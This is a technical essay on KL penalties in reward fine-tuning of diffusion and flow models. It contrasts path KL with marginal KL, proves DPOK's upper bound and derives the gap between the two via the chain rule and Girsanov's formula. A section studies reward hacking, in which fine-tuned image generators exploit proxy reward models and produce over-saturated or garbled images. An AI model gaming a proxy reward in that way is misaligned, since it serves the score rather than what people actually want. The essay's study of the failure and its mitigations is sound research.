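# Path KL and marginal KL as penalties in the reward fine-tuning of diffusion models

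## Reward fine-tuning of diffusion models and two ways to measure drift

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of images. Many then add a shorter round of training called reward fine-tuning, in which an automatic scorer grades images the model has just made and the training raises the probability of images with high grades. Because the scorer is imperfect, the training objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

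The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Researchers can compute it over the finished images or over the whole sequence of partly denoised images that led up to them, and the two choices give different values. In much of the literature, researchers want the KL over finished images but compute the KL over the whole sequence.

### From noise to image

Time runs backwards in the usual notation: x_T is the starting noise and x_0 is the final image. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, one of the first papers to fine-tune a text-to-image model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, write the process as a chain of random draws:

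p(x_T) = N(0, I),  p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) = N(μ_θ(x_t, t), Σ_t)

The sampler draws x_T from a standard Gaussian, with an independent random number for each coordinate of the image. It then draws x_{T−1} from a Gaussian whose centre μ_θ depends on x_T, draws x_{T−2} from a Gaussian whose centre depends on x_{T−1}, and so on for T steps. A neural network with weights θ computes the centres. Fan and colleagues keep the spread Σ_t fixed, so fine-tuning changes only the centres. Each step's distribution also depends on the text prompt, which the formulas here omit.

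The network gets its skill from a simple exercise. Take a clean image x_0, mix it with Gaussian noise ε to get x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, and train the network to estimate ε from x_t. (The schedule ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so that x_T is almost pure noise.) The estimate ε_θ fixes the centre of the next step:

μ_θ(x_t, t) = [x_t − (1 − α_t) ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)] / √α_t,  with α_t = ᾱ_t / ᾱ_{t−1}

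Some papers use the score instead of the noise. The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images at step t, and it points from x_t towards more probable images. The score estimate is the network output rescaled and with its sign flipped, −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) (*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, 2026).

Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, predict a velocity. Their usual mixture is x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the velocity is v = ε − x_0. Given x_t and v, the noise is x_t + (1 − t) v and the clean image is x_t − t v. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the best possible predictors of noise, clean image, score and velocity determine one another at every t. Converting between these predictions multiplies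 squared errors by a factor that depends only on t, so a penalty on the squared difference between two networks' velocities is also a penalty on the squared difference between their scores, with different weights on the steps.

The amount of randomness in each step is a free choice. Lai and colleagues describe a family of samplers, indexed by a noise level γ(t) ≥ 0, that all produce the same distribution of x_t at every t. With γ = 0, the sampler is deterministic, so the starting noise alone determines the image. With larger γ, the sampler adds fresh noise and adjusts its drift to compensate, up to the "memoryless" samplers, whose final image is independent of the starting noise. The distributions match exactly only with exact predictions in continuous time, so the match is approximate for real networks with a few dozen steps. Reinforcement learning needs some randomness to explore, so Flow-GRPO,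 a popular method for flow models, replaces the deterministic sampler with a noisy counterpart during training.

### Reward models and reward hacking

A reward model takes an image and its prompt and returns a number. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the training data for two common reward models. HPSv2 was trained on about 434,000 images arranged in pairs, with one annotator choosing the better image in each. PickScore was trained on the choices of people using a web application, who wrote their own prompts and then picked one of two images or declared a tie. Other rewards are rule-based. For example, an object detector counts the wolves in an image, or text-recognition software checks the spelling on a shop sign.

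All of these rewards are proxies for what people want. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learned reward is accurate only on images like those in its training data, while a rule-based reward measures one attribute and ignores the rest of the image. Fine-tuning pushes the generator towards any images that score well, including those for which the score is a poor measure of what people want.

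Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward while true quality stays flat or falls. Some definitions are stricter. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the true objective to get worse. In the definition by He and colleagues, a proxy is hackable if some model that maximises it has a lower true reward than the model the training started from. The looser definition is more practical because nobody can query the true reward directly, and a score that climbs for thousands of steps with no visible gain is already a bad sign.

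Over-saturated colour is a typical result, and it appeared when Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, fine-tuned the open image generator FLUX.1-dev on the HPSv2 reward. On UniGenBench, the team's own test of how faithfully images follow their prompts, the overall score fell from 61.30 to 58.77, and the score for adherence to a requested style fell from 83.90 to 75.20. Three automatic quality scores not used in training rose slightly (PickScore, for instance, from 22.42 to 22.62), so a researcher who looked only at those would have reported an improvement. The evidence for damage is the drop in prompt-following, as judged by another AI model, and sample images that are visibly over-saturated.

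The problem has persisted through several generations of models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage unrequested garbled text, and it adds a reward that checks for this failure. A KL penalty instead applies to any departure from the pretrained model, good or bad, so nobody has to identify the failure in advance.

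### KL divergence, in nats

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence of p from q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x) / q(x)]

with an integral in place of the sum when outcomes are continuous. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that a pretrained generator answers some prompt with a photograph half the time and a painting half the time, and that the fine-tuned generator gives photographs 90% of the time (an invented example). Then

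KL = 0.9 log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

If the fine-tuned generator produced only photographs, the figure would be log 2, or 0.693 nats. If it produced any sculptures, which the pretrained generator never does, the figure would be infinite. Swapping the two distributions changes the result of the first calculation to 0.511 nats. Here the fine-tuned model always comes first, so the average is over the images it makes.

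A nat can be read as a unit of evidence. Suppose an observer receives images from the fine-tuned generator and must work out which of the two generators made them. Each image shifts the observer's log-odds towards the right answer by KL(p ‖ q) on average, which here is 0.368 nats. Ten images would shift them by 3.68 nats on average, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 40.

### Two divergences for one model

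A run of the sampler produces a whole trajectory x_T, x_{T−1}, ..., x_0. Its probability density is the product of the steps:

p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T) = p(x_T) p_θ(x_{T−1} | x_T) ⋯ p_θ(x_0 | x_1)

Every factor is a Gaussian with a known centre and spread, so a computer can evaluate the product for any trajectory it has sampled. The density of the image alone, which statisticians call the marginal, adds up all the trajectories that end in that image:

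p_θ(x_0) = ∫ p_θ(x_0, x_1, ..., x_T) dx_1 ⋯ dx_T

This is an integral over T separate image-sized variables, with a neural network inside every factor, and it has no closed form.

Write p_pre for the pretrained model and p_θ for the fine-tuned one. The two divergences are then:

- path KL = KL(p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T) ‖ p_pre(x_0, ..., x_T))
- marginal KL = KL(p_θ(x_0) ‖ p_pre(x_0))

The names vary between papers. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), for example, uses "path-space KL" and "terminal KL", and it indexes time in the opposite direction, with X_1 as the final sample. In terms of the observer above, path KL is the evidence available from watching the entire denoising run, and marginal KL is the evidence available from seeing only the finished image. Someone who watches the entire run can always ignore the earlier frames, so path KL is at least as large as marginal KL.

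A toy model shows how much path KL and marginal KL can differ (own construction). Let the starting noise be one fair coin flip, and let the "image" be a single symbol, heads or tails. The pretrained model copies the coin with probability 0.9 and reverses it with probability 0.1. The fine-tuned model swaps these probabilities. Both models output heads half the time, so the marginal KL is zero. The path KL is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9 ≈ 1.76 nats, because anyone who sees the coin as well as the output can usually tell which model is running. A path KL penalty would therefore penalize the fine-tuned model for a change that users could not detect from any number of finished images.

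### The objective and its exact solution

With a penalty on the images themselves, reward fine-tuning looks for the distribution p that maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(x_0)] − β KL(p(x_0) ‖ p_pre(x_0))

where r is the proxy reward and the penalty weight β > 0 sets the price of drift, in units of reward per nat. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, start from this objective, as do many others.

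It has an exact solution. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, obtain it with Lagrange multipliers, but a substitution is enough. Define

p_tilt(x_0) = p_pre(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z

where the constant Z = ∫ p_pre(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) dx_0, assumed finite, makes the total probability 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(p_tilt / p_pre) + β log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective, and the p_pre terms cancel:

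J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p_tilt)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p_tilt, so p_tilt is the only distribution that maximizes the objective. It is called the exponential tilt, and it is the pretrained distribution with every image reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. A real network may fail to reach this optimum.

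The constant Z cancels when we compare two images a and b, as He and colleagues do:

p_tilt(a) / p_tilt(b) = [p_pre(a) / p_pre(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

Suppose output a has a reward exactly 1 higher than output b. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds in favour of a by e, about 2.7. If the pretrained model produced the two equally often, a now gets 73% of their combined probability. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, so a gets almost all of it. If a was instead a thousand times rarer than b under the pretrained model, it is still about 370 times rarer at β = 1, but 22 times more common at β = 0.1. All figures here are our own arithmetic.

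Whether that is desirable depends on what a is, because the formula includes the proxy reward and the pretrained probabilities but not true quality. If a is a garish picture that the reward model happens to like, the smaller β has led to reward hacking, but if a is a correct rendering of "Four wolves in the park", one of the prompts on which Fan et al. saw the pretrained model miscount, the larger β has blocked a real improvement. He et al. criticise uniform KL penalties in general for this, and propose penalising only images whose rewards look untrustworthy. The value of β also has to be read relative to the scale of the reward, since a gap of 1 is large for a reward that runs from 0 to 1 and small for one that runs from 0 to 100.

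All of this assumes a penalty on marginal KL, which nobody can compute directly. Fan and colleagues wanted to use it because an image generator discards its intermediate states, so it makes sense to compare only the final images. In a language model, they note, the KL covers the whole sequence of tokens because the whole sequence is the output. Since they couldn't compute the marginal KL, they penalized a sum of per-step divergences that bounds it from above, and later work has largely followed them. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) starts with the marginal objective and then substitutes a step-level one for the same reason. Passaro and colleagues object that such penalties act on the sampling dynamics, whereas diversity and faithfulness to the pretrained model are properties of the final images.

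The coin example shows that the objection can be right in principle, but not how much it matters for a real generator with a real reward model. If path KL stays below some number of nats during a training run, what can we conclude about the images?

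## DPOK's per-step penalty and why it is an upper bound

Path KL is an upper bound on marginal KL, so if the trajectories have drifted by at most 5 nats, the images have too. Lemma 4.2 of *DPOK* proves this for diffusion models, and it is the usual justification for penalising trajectories when only the images matter. Black and colleagues independently developed a similar reinforcement learning method, DDPO, in 2023, but Fan and colleagues list the systematic analysis of KL penalties as unique to *DPOK*. The lemma has since been applied to robotics in *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tunes a robot controller that produces a sequence of movements by denoising. *FDPP* aims to limit the KL between final action sequences but has no closed form for it, so it uses an upper bound instead, citing Lemma 4.2.

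### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process. At each moment the system is in some state, and an agent picks an action using a rule called its policy. The system then moves to a new state, which depends only on the old state and the action, and the agent may collect a reward. Fan and colleagues fit the sampler into this scheme as follows:

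- The state is the prompt together with the current noisy image x_t.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}.
- The policy is the denoising step p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t).
- The transition is trivial, because the chosen action simply becomes the next state.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores x_0.

All the randomness after the starting noise comes from the policy, so the sampler noise doubles as exploration.

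Training needs the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the network's weights. The expected reward is the integral of p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T) r(x_0) over all trajectories. Under mild continuity assumptions, the gradient can move inside the integral, where ∇p_θ = p_θ ∇log p_θ. The log of the trajectory density is a sum over steps, and the starting noise drops out because its density does not depend on the weights. This leaves

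∇_θ E[r(x_0)] = E[ r(x_0) Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ]

The trainer runs the sampler, scores the image, and adjusts the weights so that every step of a high-scoring run becomes more probable. This doesn't require the gradient of the reward model, so it works even when the reward isn't differentiable. Fan and colleagues considered differentiating through the whole chain of steps instead, but judged that this would use too much memory and risk numerical instability.

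The reward is easy to handle because it depends only on the final image x_0. Averaging r(x_0) over trajectories gives the same number as averaging it over final images, so the density of an image isn't needed. The marginal KL does require that density, which is an integral over trajectories. Because this integral is inside a logarithm, averaging over sampled trajectories does not give the marginal KL.

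### The proof of Lemma 4.2

For any one prompt, the lemma is

KL(p_θ(x_0) ‖ p_pre(x_0)) ≤ Σ_{t=1}^{T} E_{x_t ∼ p_θ} [ KL(p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ‖ p_pre(x_{t−1} | x_t)) ]

The bound requires both models to be Markov chains, meaning that each step depends only on the current noisy image and the prompt, and to draw x_T from the same standard Gaussian. The average on the right-hand side is over noisy images that the fine-tuned model generates.

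**From images to trajectories.** The first line of the proof uses the data processing inequality, which *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) states for any "kernel", a rule that turns each input into a (possibly random) output. Passing two distributions through the same kernel can never increase the KL between them. Here the kernel takes a whole trajectory and keeps only x_0, so the marginal KL is at most the path KL.

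The inequality has a short proof, which *From Score Approximation to Distribution Approximation in Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2026) bases on Jensen's inequality. The version here is a rearrangement of our own. Fix a final image x_0 and consider all the fine-tuned model's trajectories that end there. The ratio of the image densities is an average of the ratios of the trajectory densities:

p_pre(x_0) / p_θ(x_0) = E_{p_θ} [ p_pre(x_0, ..., x_T) / p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T) | x_0 ]

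Jensen's inequality says that minus the log of an average is at most the average of minus the log. Applied to this equation, it gives

log[p_θ(x_0) / p_pre(x_0)] ≤ E_{p_θ} [ log( p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T) / p_pre(x_0, ..., x_T) ) | x_0 ]

Averaging both sides over the fine-tuned model's images gives marginal KL on the left and path KL on the right. The two are equal only if all trajectories that end at the same image have the same trajectory ratio.

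**From trajectories to steps.** Each trajectory density is a product, so the log of their ratio is a sum:

log[p_θ(x_0, ..., x_T) / p_pre(x_0, ..., x_T)] = log[p(x_T) / p(x_T)] + Σ_t log[p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_pre(x_{t−1} | x_t)]

The first term on the right is log 1 = 0 because both models draw their starting noise from the same distribution. For the step-t term, averaging over x_{t−1} with x_t fixed gives, by definition, the KL between the two models' next-step distributions at x_t. Averaging this KL over x_t and then summing over t gives the sum in the lemma.

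In this second part, the sum of per-step divergences exactly equals the path KL. The lemma's inequality comes only from discarding the intermediate images.

Fan and colleagues say that their argument resembles the proof of Theorem 1 in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), which bounds the KL between real data and the model in ordinary training. There, one process starts from heavily noised real images and the other from pure Gaussian noise, so the bound includes a term for the mismatch between the two starting distributions. In fine-tuning, that term is zero because both models draw their starting noise from the same Gaussian.

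Stable Diffusion, the generator in the DPOK experiments, denoises a compressed representation called a latent and then decodes it into pixels. Strictly speaking, x_0 in the lemma is the latent. Because both models use the same fixed decoder, the data processing inequality applies again, and the bound also holds for the pixels.

### What one step costs

Both models' steps are Gaussian with the same variance σ_t² in every coordinate, so each divergence has a simple formula:

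KL(p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ‖ p_pre(x_{t−1} | x_t)) = ‖μ_θ(x_t, t) − μ_pre(x_t, t)‖² / (2σ_t²)

To see why, take a single coordinate x. The log-ratio of the two densities is [(x − μ_pre)² − (x − μ_θ)²] / (2σ_t²). When x is drawn from the fine-tuned model, the first square has mean σ_t² + (μ_θ − μ_pre)² and the second has mean σ_t². The variances cancel, leaving (μ_θ − μ_pre)² / (2σ_t²). Because the coordinates are independent, the KL for the whole step is the sum of these terms.

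Substituting the formula for μ from the noise prediction gives the same quantity in terms of network outputs:

(1 − α_t)² / [2σ_t² α_t (1 − ᾱ_t)] × ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_pre(x_t, t)‖²

Evaluating the penalty therefore takes one extra run of the pretrained network on each noisy image. The penalty depends on the sampler's variance as well as on how far the means have moved. For a fixed shift in the means, halving σ_t² doubles the KL.

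Small shifts also add up across coordinates. Stable Diffusion v1.5 represents a 512 × 512 image with a latent of 16,384 numbers. If fine-tuning moves each of them by 1% of the step's standard deviation, the step adds 16,384 × 0.0001 / 2 ≈ 0.82 nats to path KL. Over 50 such steps, path KL reaches about 41 nats (our own arithmetic). By the lemma, marginal KL is at most that large, but it could be much smaller.

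### The same sum in language models

Trainers use the same kind of penalty for language models, which write a response one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) states that the KL between two models' distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of their next-token KLs. This is the chain-rule half of the DPOK proof, with tokens in place of noisy images. There is no data-processing step because the output includes every token in the sequence. For any sampled response, a trainer can compute the exact log-ratio of the two models' probabilities by adding up the token log-ratios.

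The equality depends on counting the whole response as the output. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, train language models on mathematics with a reward that checks only the final answer. Many chains of reasoning lead to the same answer, so the token sum would be an upper bound on the KL between distributions of final answers, just as the per-step sum is an upper bound for image models.

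### The gradient term that DPOK drops

With the bound in hand, Fan and colleagues train on the expected reward minus a weighted sum of the per-step KLs. Fine-tuning affects that sum in two ways. It changes how much the two models disagree at a given noisy image, and it changes which noisy images the model visits. Writing KL_t(x_t) for the divergence at step t, the exact gradient has a part for each:

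∇_θ path KL = Σ_t E[ ∇_θ KL_t(x_t) ] + Σ_t E[ KL_t(x_t) Σ_{t′>t} ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t′−1} | x_{t′}) ]

Since time runs from T down to 0, the steps t′ > t happen before step t. The second part makes each step less likely to lead to later noisy images on which the two models disagree. DPOK keeps only the first part. Fan and colleagues write that computing the extra sums is less efficient and that, in their experience, the first part alone "already works well".

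The lemma holds regardless of how the model is trained, so the sum of per-step KLs is still an upper bound on marginal KL. But the update no longer follows the gradient of that sum. The reward gradient still reaches every step, so early steps get full credit for reward that later steps produce but no penalty for the KL at those steps.

In a made-up example with β = 1, the sampler first draws layout A or layout B, and the pretrained model picks each half the time. Layout A always ends in an image with reward 1. Under the pretrained model, layout B ends in an image with reward 3 in 5% of runs and reward 0 in the rest. The best final step for layout B raises the 5% to 51%, which gives an average reward of 1.54 and a KL penalty of 0.87 nats. DPOK's update finds this step correctly because there are no later penalties for it to ignore. Subtracting the penalty leaves B with a value of 0.67, compared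 with 1 for A, so the true optimum picks B in 42% of runs. DPOK's update ignores that penalty when choosing the layout, so it uses 1.54 as B's value and picks B in 63% of runs. The resulting path KL is 0.59 nats, compared with 0.38 at the true optimum, and the objective is 0.76 instead of 0.85.

The effect of dropping part of the gradient should depend on how far the model has moved from the pretrained one. The kept part shrinks in proportion to the shift in the means, while the dropped part contains KL_t itself and shrinks with the square of the shift (our own derivation), so the omission matters little near the pretrained model. It also matters little if the later KL is about the same whatever the earlier steps do, because changing those steps would then barely reduce it.

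Language-model trainers have the same choice, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Tang and Munos show that per-token losses give at best a partial gradient, for this reason. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 70 billion by minimising the KL between them, a task where the two distributions start far apart. The full-sequence gradient reduced the KL faster than the best per-token version, and reducing its noise helped further.

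Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, prefer the partial version. They find that the full gradient does not help in long reasoning and tool-use tasks, which they attribute to long sequences and reliable rewards. The first reason may also apply to a sampler with dozens of steps, but the second does not apply well to image reward models, because the penalty is used precisely because those models are unreliable. Zhang and Ba also measure KL from a moving average of the model's recent weights, so their penalty is not meant to keep the model near a fixed starting point.

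Shah and colleagues report that setups with unbiased gradients did better on maths and science tests, but some of their worst results do not apply to DPOK. One unstable setup differentiated a sampled log-ratio, whose gradient averages exactly zero, so the penalty only added noise. DPOK differentiates the closed-form Gaussian KL, which does pull each step back towards the pretrained model.

The nearest test on a diffusion model is *DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned the text-to-speech model WaveGrad 2 with ten denoising steps. *DLPO* compared DPOK with a variant that subtracts the KL from the reward, so that the updates to early steps also take later divergence into account. On 200 unseen texts, the training reward, a predicted quality rating from 1 to 5, was 2.90 for the original model, 3.18 for DPOK and 3.02 for the variant. Scores from a second automatic rater, not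 used in training, were 3.74, 3.76 and 3.73 respectively. The variant's reward also began to fall after about 120 rounds of training, while DPOK's held steady.

DPOK's shortcut did no visible harm there and may have helped, since a gradient estimated from whole-run scores is noisier than one computed from a closed formula. But this is only one comparison, on audio, at a single setting of the weights. The paper also describes the penalty as a difference between noise predictions, without the step-dependent factor that would make it a KL.

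### What the DPOK experiments measured

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The reward was ImageReward, a model trained on human ratings of images. They compared its scores with new human judgments of image pairs, where random guessing would match the human preference 50% of the time. ImageReward matched it in 86% of pairs for prompts about colour, 74% for prompts about counting, and only 65% for complex prompts from real users.

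DPOK's main experiments used a separate model for each of four short prompts. Each run generated 20,000 images in batches of 10 and took five gradient steps per batch, or 10,000 steps in total. The reward had weight 10 and the KL sum had weight 0.01. Dividing by the reward weight gives β = 0.001 in the notation used here, so a gain of one unit of ImageReward offsets 1,000 nats of path KL, which makes the penalty on drift very weak.

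Fan and colleagues tested the penalty itself in a single comparison on one prompt, "A green colored rabbit". They trained with and without the KL term and scored 50 images from each model. The model trained with the penalty reached both a high ImageReward and a high aesthetic score (from a separate automatic predictor), while the one trained without it could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. The sample images support this, and the failure is a familiar form of reward hacking. But with only one prompt and one penalty weight, the comparison cannot show how the damage varies with β, or whether another form of restraint would have worked as well.

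Fan and colleagues ran the same comparison for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on a fixed set of 20,000 images from the pretrained model and gives more weight to the high-scoring ones. Its penalty approximates the KL in the opposite direction, with the pretrained model as the first argument. The penalty reduced over-saturation but generally lowered ImageReward. They attribute the difference between the two methods to the images on which the penalty is computed. Reinforcement learning uses images from the current model, while supervised fine-tuning uses only the fixed set. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in their objectives and in the direction of the KL, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

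Drift from the original model can be good, as another single-prompt run shows. Given "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After fine-tuning, it drew flowers, and the average ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

For training on many prompts at once, Fan and colleagues cut the KL weight to 0.001 and raised the number of generated images to 50,000. They also trained a second network to predict the reward from a half-finished image, and subtracted its prediction to make the gradient less noisy. The results average 30 images per prompt:

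| Training prompts | Images scored per model | ImageReward, original → fine-tuned | Aesthetic score, original → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 from MS-COCO | 3,120 | 0.22 → 0.55 | 5.39 → 5.43 |
| 183 from DrawBench | 5,490 | 0.13 → 0.58 | 5.31 → 5.35 |

The reward rose on both sets and the aesthetic score did not fall. But the table has no row for a model trained without the penalty, so it doesn't show whether the KL term contributed to these results. The term's low weight is some reason to doubt that it did. With the reward weight still at 10, β is 0.0001, so one unit of reward offsets the penalty for 10,000 nats of KL.

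None of these experiments measured marginal KL, and Fan and colleagues do not report path KL either. Their images show that a model trained with the penalty can produce better-looking results than one trained without it, but not how many nats either model had moved from the pretrained model, or how much of the path KL came from the change in the distribution of final images.

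## The exact difference between path KL and marginal KL

DPOK's bound is an inequality because its proof discards any evidence that x_1 to x_T carry about which model generated them. Keeping that evidence as a separate term turns the bound into an equation.

### Splitting the trajectory at the image

Any trajectory density factors into the density of the final image and the density of everything before it, given that image:

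p(x_0, ..., x_T) = p(x_0) p(x_1, ..., x_T | x_0)

Take the log-ratio of the two models' densities and average it over the fine-tuned model's trajectories. The first factor contributes the marginal KL, and the second contributes the rest:

path KL = marginal KL + E_{x_0 ∼ p_θ} [ KL( p_θ(x_1, ..., x_T | x_0) ‖ p_pre(x_1, ..., x_T | x_0) ) ]

The last term is the gap. For each image made by the fine-tuned model, it compares how the two models would have arrived at that image. If both would have passed through the same noisy images with the same probabilities, the image adds nothing to the gap, however much more often the fine-tuned model produces it. Passaro and colleagues give this decomposition in an appendix. It is also a standard tool in the theory of pretraining. For example, *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* splits a path KL first at the data end and then at the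 noise end to derive the training objective.

For the observer who has to guess which model is running, the gap is the additional evidence that the earlier frames provide after the observer has seen the finished image. In the coin example, the image provided no evidence, so the gap was the full 1.76 nats.

The gap also breaks up into steps. A Markov chain read backwards is still a Markov chain, so the history of an image is a sequence of noising steps from x_0 up to x_T, and

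gap = Σ_{t=1}^{T} E_{x_{t−1} ∼ p_θ} [ KL( p_θ(x_t | x_{t−1}) ‖ p_pre(x_t | x_{t−1}) ) ]

This looks just like the sum in *DPOK* with the arrows reversed, but nobody can evaluate it in the same way. The network supplies p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t). By Bayes' rule, the noising step is

p_θ(x_t | x_{t−1}) = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) p_θ(x_t) / p_θ(x_{t−1})

and p_θ(x_t) and p_θ(x_{t−1}) are intractable, so a trainer cannot compute the gap and subtract it from the penalty.

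Applying the chain rule in both directions to a single pair (x_t, x_{t−1}) shows where the nats go at each step (our own rearrangement):

KL at x_{t−1} − KL at x_t = denoising-step KL − noising-step KL

"KL at x_t" means the divergence between the two models' distributions of x_t alone. A penalty on trajectories counts the full denoising-step KL, but the KL between these distributions changes over the step by the denoising-step KL minus the noising-step KL. This difference can be zero, or negative if the step brings the two distributions closer together.

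### Girsanov's formula

With many small steps, sums over steps become integrals over time, and both path KL and the gap take a simple form. Suppose that in a short time h the sampler moves from x_t to

x_{t−h} = x_t + h b(x_t, t) + σ_t √h ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The drift b is the average movement per unit of time in the direction of sampling, from noise to image, and σ_t is the strength of the sampler noise. Fine-tuning replaces the drift b_pre with b_θ and leaves σ_t alone. Write Δb for b_θ − b_pre.

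The two models' next steps are then Gaussians with means h Δb apart and variance σ_t² h. Using the formula for the cost of one step, the KL for the step is h² ‖Δb‖² / (2σ_t² h), which is h ‖Δb‖² / (2σ_t²). Adding up the steps and letting h shrink gives

path KL = ½ ∫_0^T E_{x_t ∼ p_θ} [ ‖Δb(x_t, t)‖² / σ_t² ] dt

This formula follows directly from Girsanov's theorem, which describes the effect of changing the drift of a random process. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* gives a full proof. On one trajectory of the fine-tuned model, the log-ratio of the two path probabilities is half the integral of ‖Δb‖²/σ_t² plus a random term driven by the sampler noise. The random term averages to zero, so only the integral term remains in the average. *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) gives the same derivation for flow models.

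Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence*, use the formula to keep a controlled system close to a reference behaviour. For the formula to hold, they assume that both processes have the same noise, that the noise acts in every direction, and that Novikov's condition holds, meaning the average of exp(½ ∫ ‖Δb‖²/σ_t² dt) over the reference process is finite. They warn that the formula may fail if the control also changes the noise, because one process may then follow paths that the other never would.

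A change in noise is much worse for path KL than a change in drift because its total grows without limit as the number of steps increases. By our own calculation, if fine-tuning raised the standard deviation of every step by 1%, each coordinate would add about 0.0001 nats per step. A latent of 16,384 numbers would then add about 1.6 nats per step, or 82 nats over 50 steps and 163 over 100. A change in drift adds less per step as the steps get shorter, so its total converges. Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the standard deviation of each step fixed.

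For flow models it helps to have the formula in terms of velocities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, work with a family of samplers indexed by a noise level η ≥ 0, with t running from 1 at the noise end to 0 at the image end. The sampler noise is σ_t² = 2tη/(1 − t). At η = 0 the sampler is deterministic, and at η = 1 it is the exact time reversal of the process that mixes noise into clean images. Changing the velocity by Δv changes the drift by (1 + η)Δv in size, so for constant η

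path KL = (1 + η)²/(4η) × ∫_0^1 [(1 − t)/t] E‖Δv(x_t, t)‖² dt

Because of the time weight (1 − t)/t, a given change in velocity adds more to path KL near the image end than near the noise end. The factor in front equals 1 at η = 1 and increases as η moves away from 1 in either direction. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* uses a sampler with η = 1. With its time axis reversed, its estimate of path KL for each step is h‖Δv‖²(1 − t)/t, which matches this formula.

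### The gap in continuous time

We can find the gap between path KL and marginal KL by tracking KL(p_t ‖ q_t) during sampling, where p_t and q_t are the distributions of x_t under the fine-tuned and pretrained models. This divergence starts at KL(p_T ‖ q_T) = 0, because both models start from the same Gaussian, and ends at the marginal KL, KL(p_0 ‖ q_0). We then need to work out how fast it grows between t = T and t = 0.

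The Fokker–Planck equation describes how drift and noise reshape a density. For the fine-tuned model it reads

−∂p_t/∂t = −∇·(p_t b_θ) + (σ_t²/2) ∇²p_t

with a minus sign on the left because sampling runs towards smaller t. The pretrained model obeys the same equation with q_t and b_pre. Put both into the time derivative of KL(p_t ‖ q_t), integrate by parts to move the derivatives off the densities, and collect terms. With g_t = ∇log(p_t/q_t), the difference between the two models' scores, the result is

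−d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = E[ g_t · Δb ] − (σ_t²/2) E‖g_t‖²

where the averages are over the fine-tuned model's x_t. The first term is the effect of the changed drift, which raises the divergence when it pushes x_t towards places that the fine-tuned model already favours. The second term is never positive. It is there because both models add the same noise, and noise blurs away differences between distributions.

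Completing the square turns this into a statement about path KL. For any vectors g and Δb,

g · Δb − (σ²/2)‖g‖² = ‖Δb‖²/(2σ²) − ½ ‖σg − Δb/σ‖²

The average of the first term on the right is Girsanov's integrand. Integrating over the whole run therefore gives

marginal KL = path KL − ½ ∫_0^T E‖σ_t g_t − Δb/σ_t‖² dt

and so

gap = ½ ∫_0^T E_{x_t ∼ p_θ} ‖ σ_t ∇log(p_t/q_t) − Δb/σ_t ‖² dt

The integrations by parts require densities that behave well far from the origin. *The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling* (2025) proves a formula for the time derivative of the KL between two diffusions, assuming that Gaussians bound both densities from above and below and that the drifts and scores grow no faster than a polynomial. It leaves checking these conditions for an approximate sampler to future work. The discrete version of the gap does not require these conditions because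 it follows from the chain rule alone.

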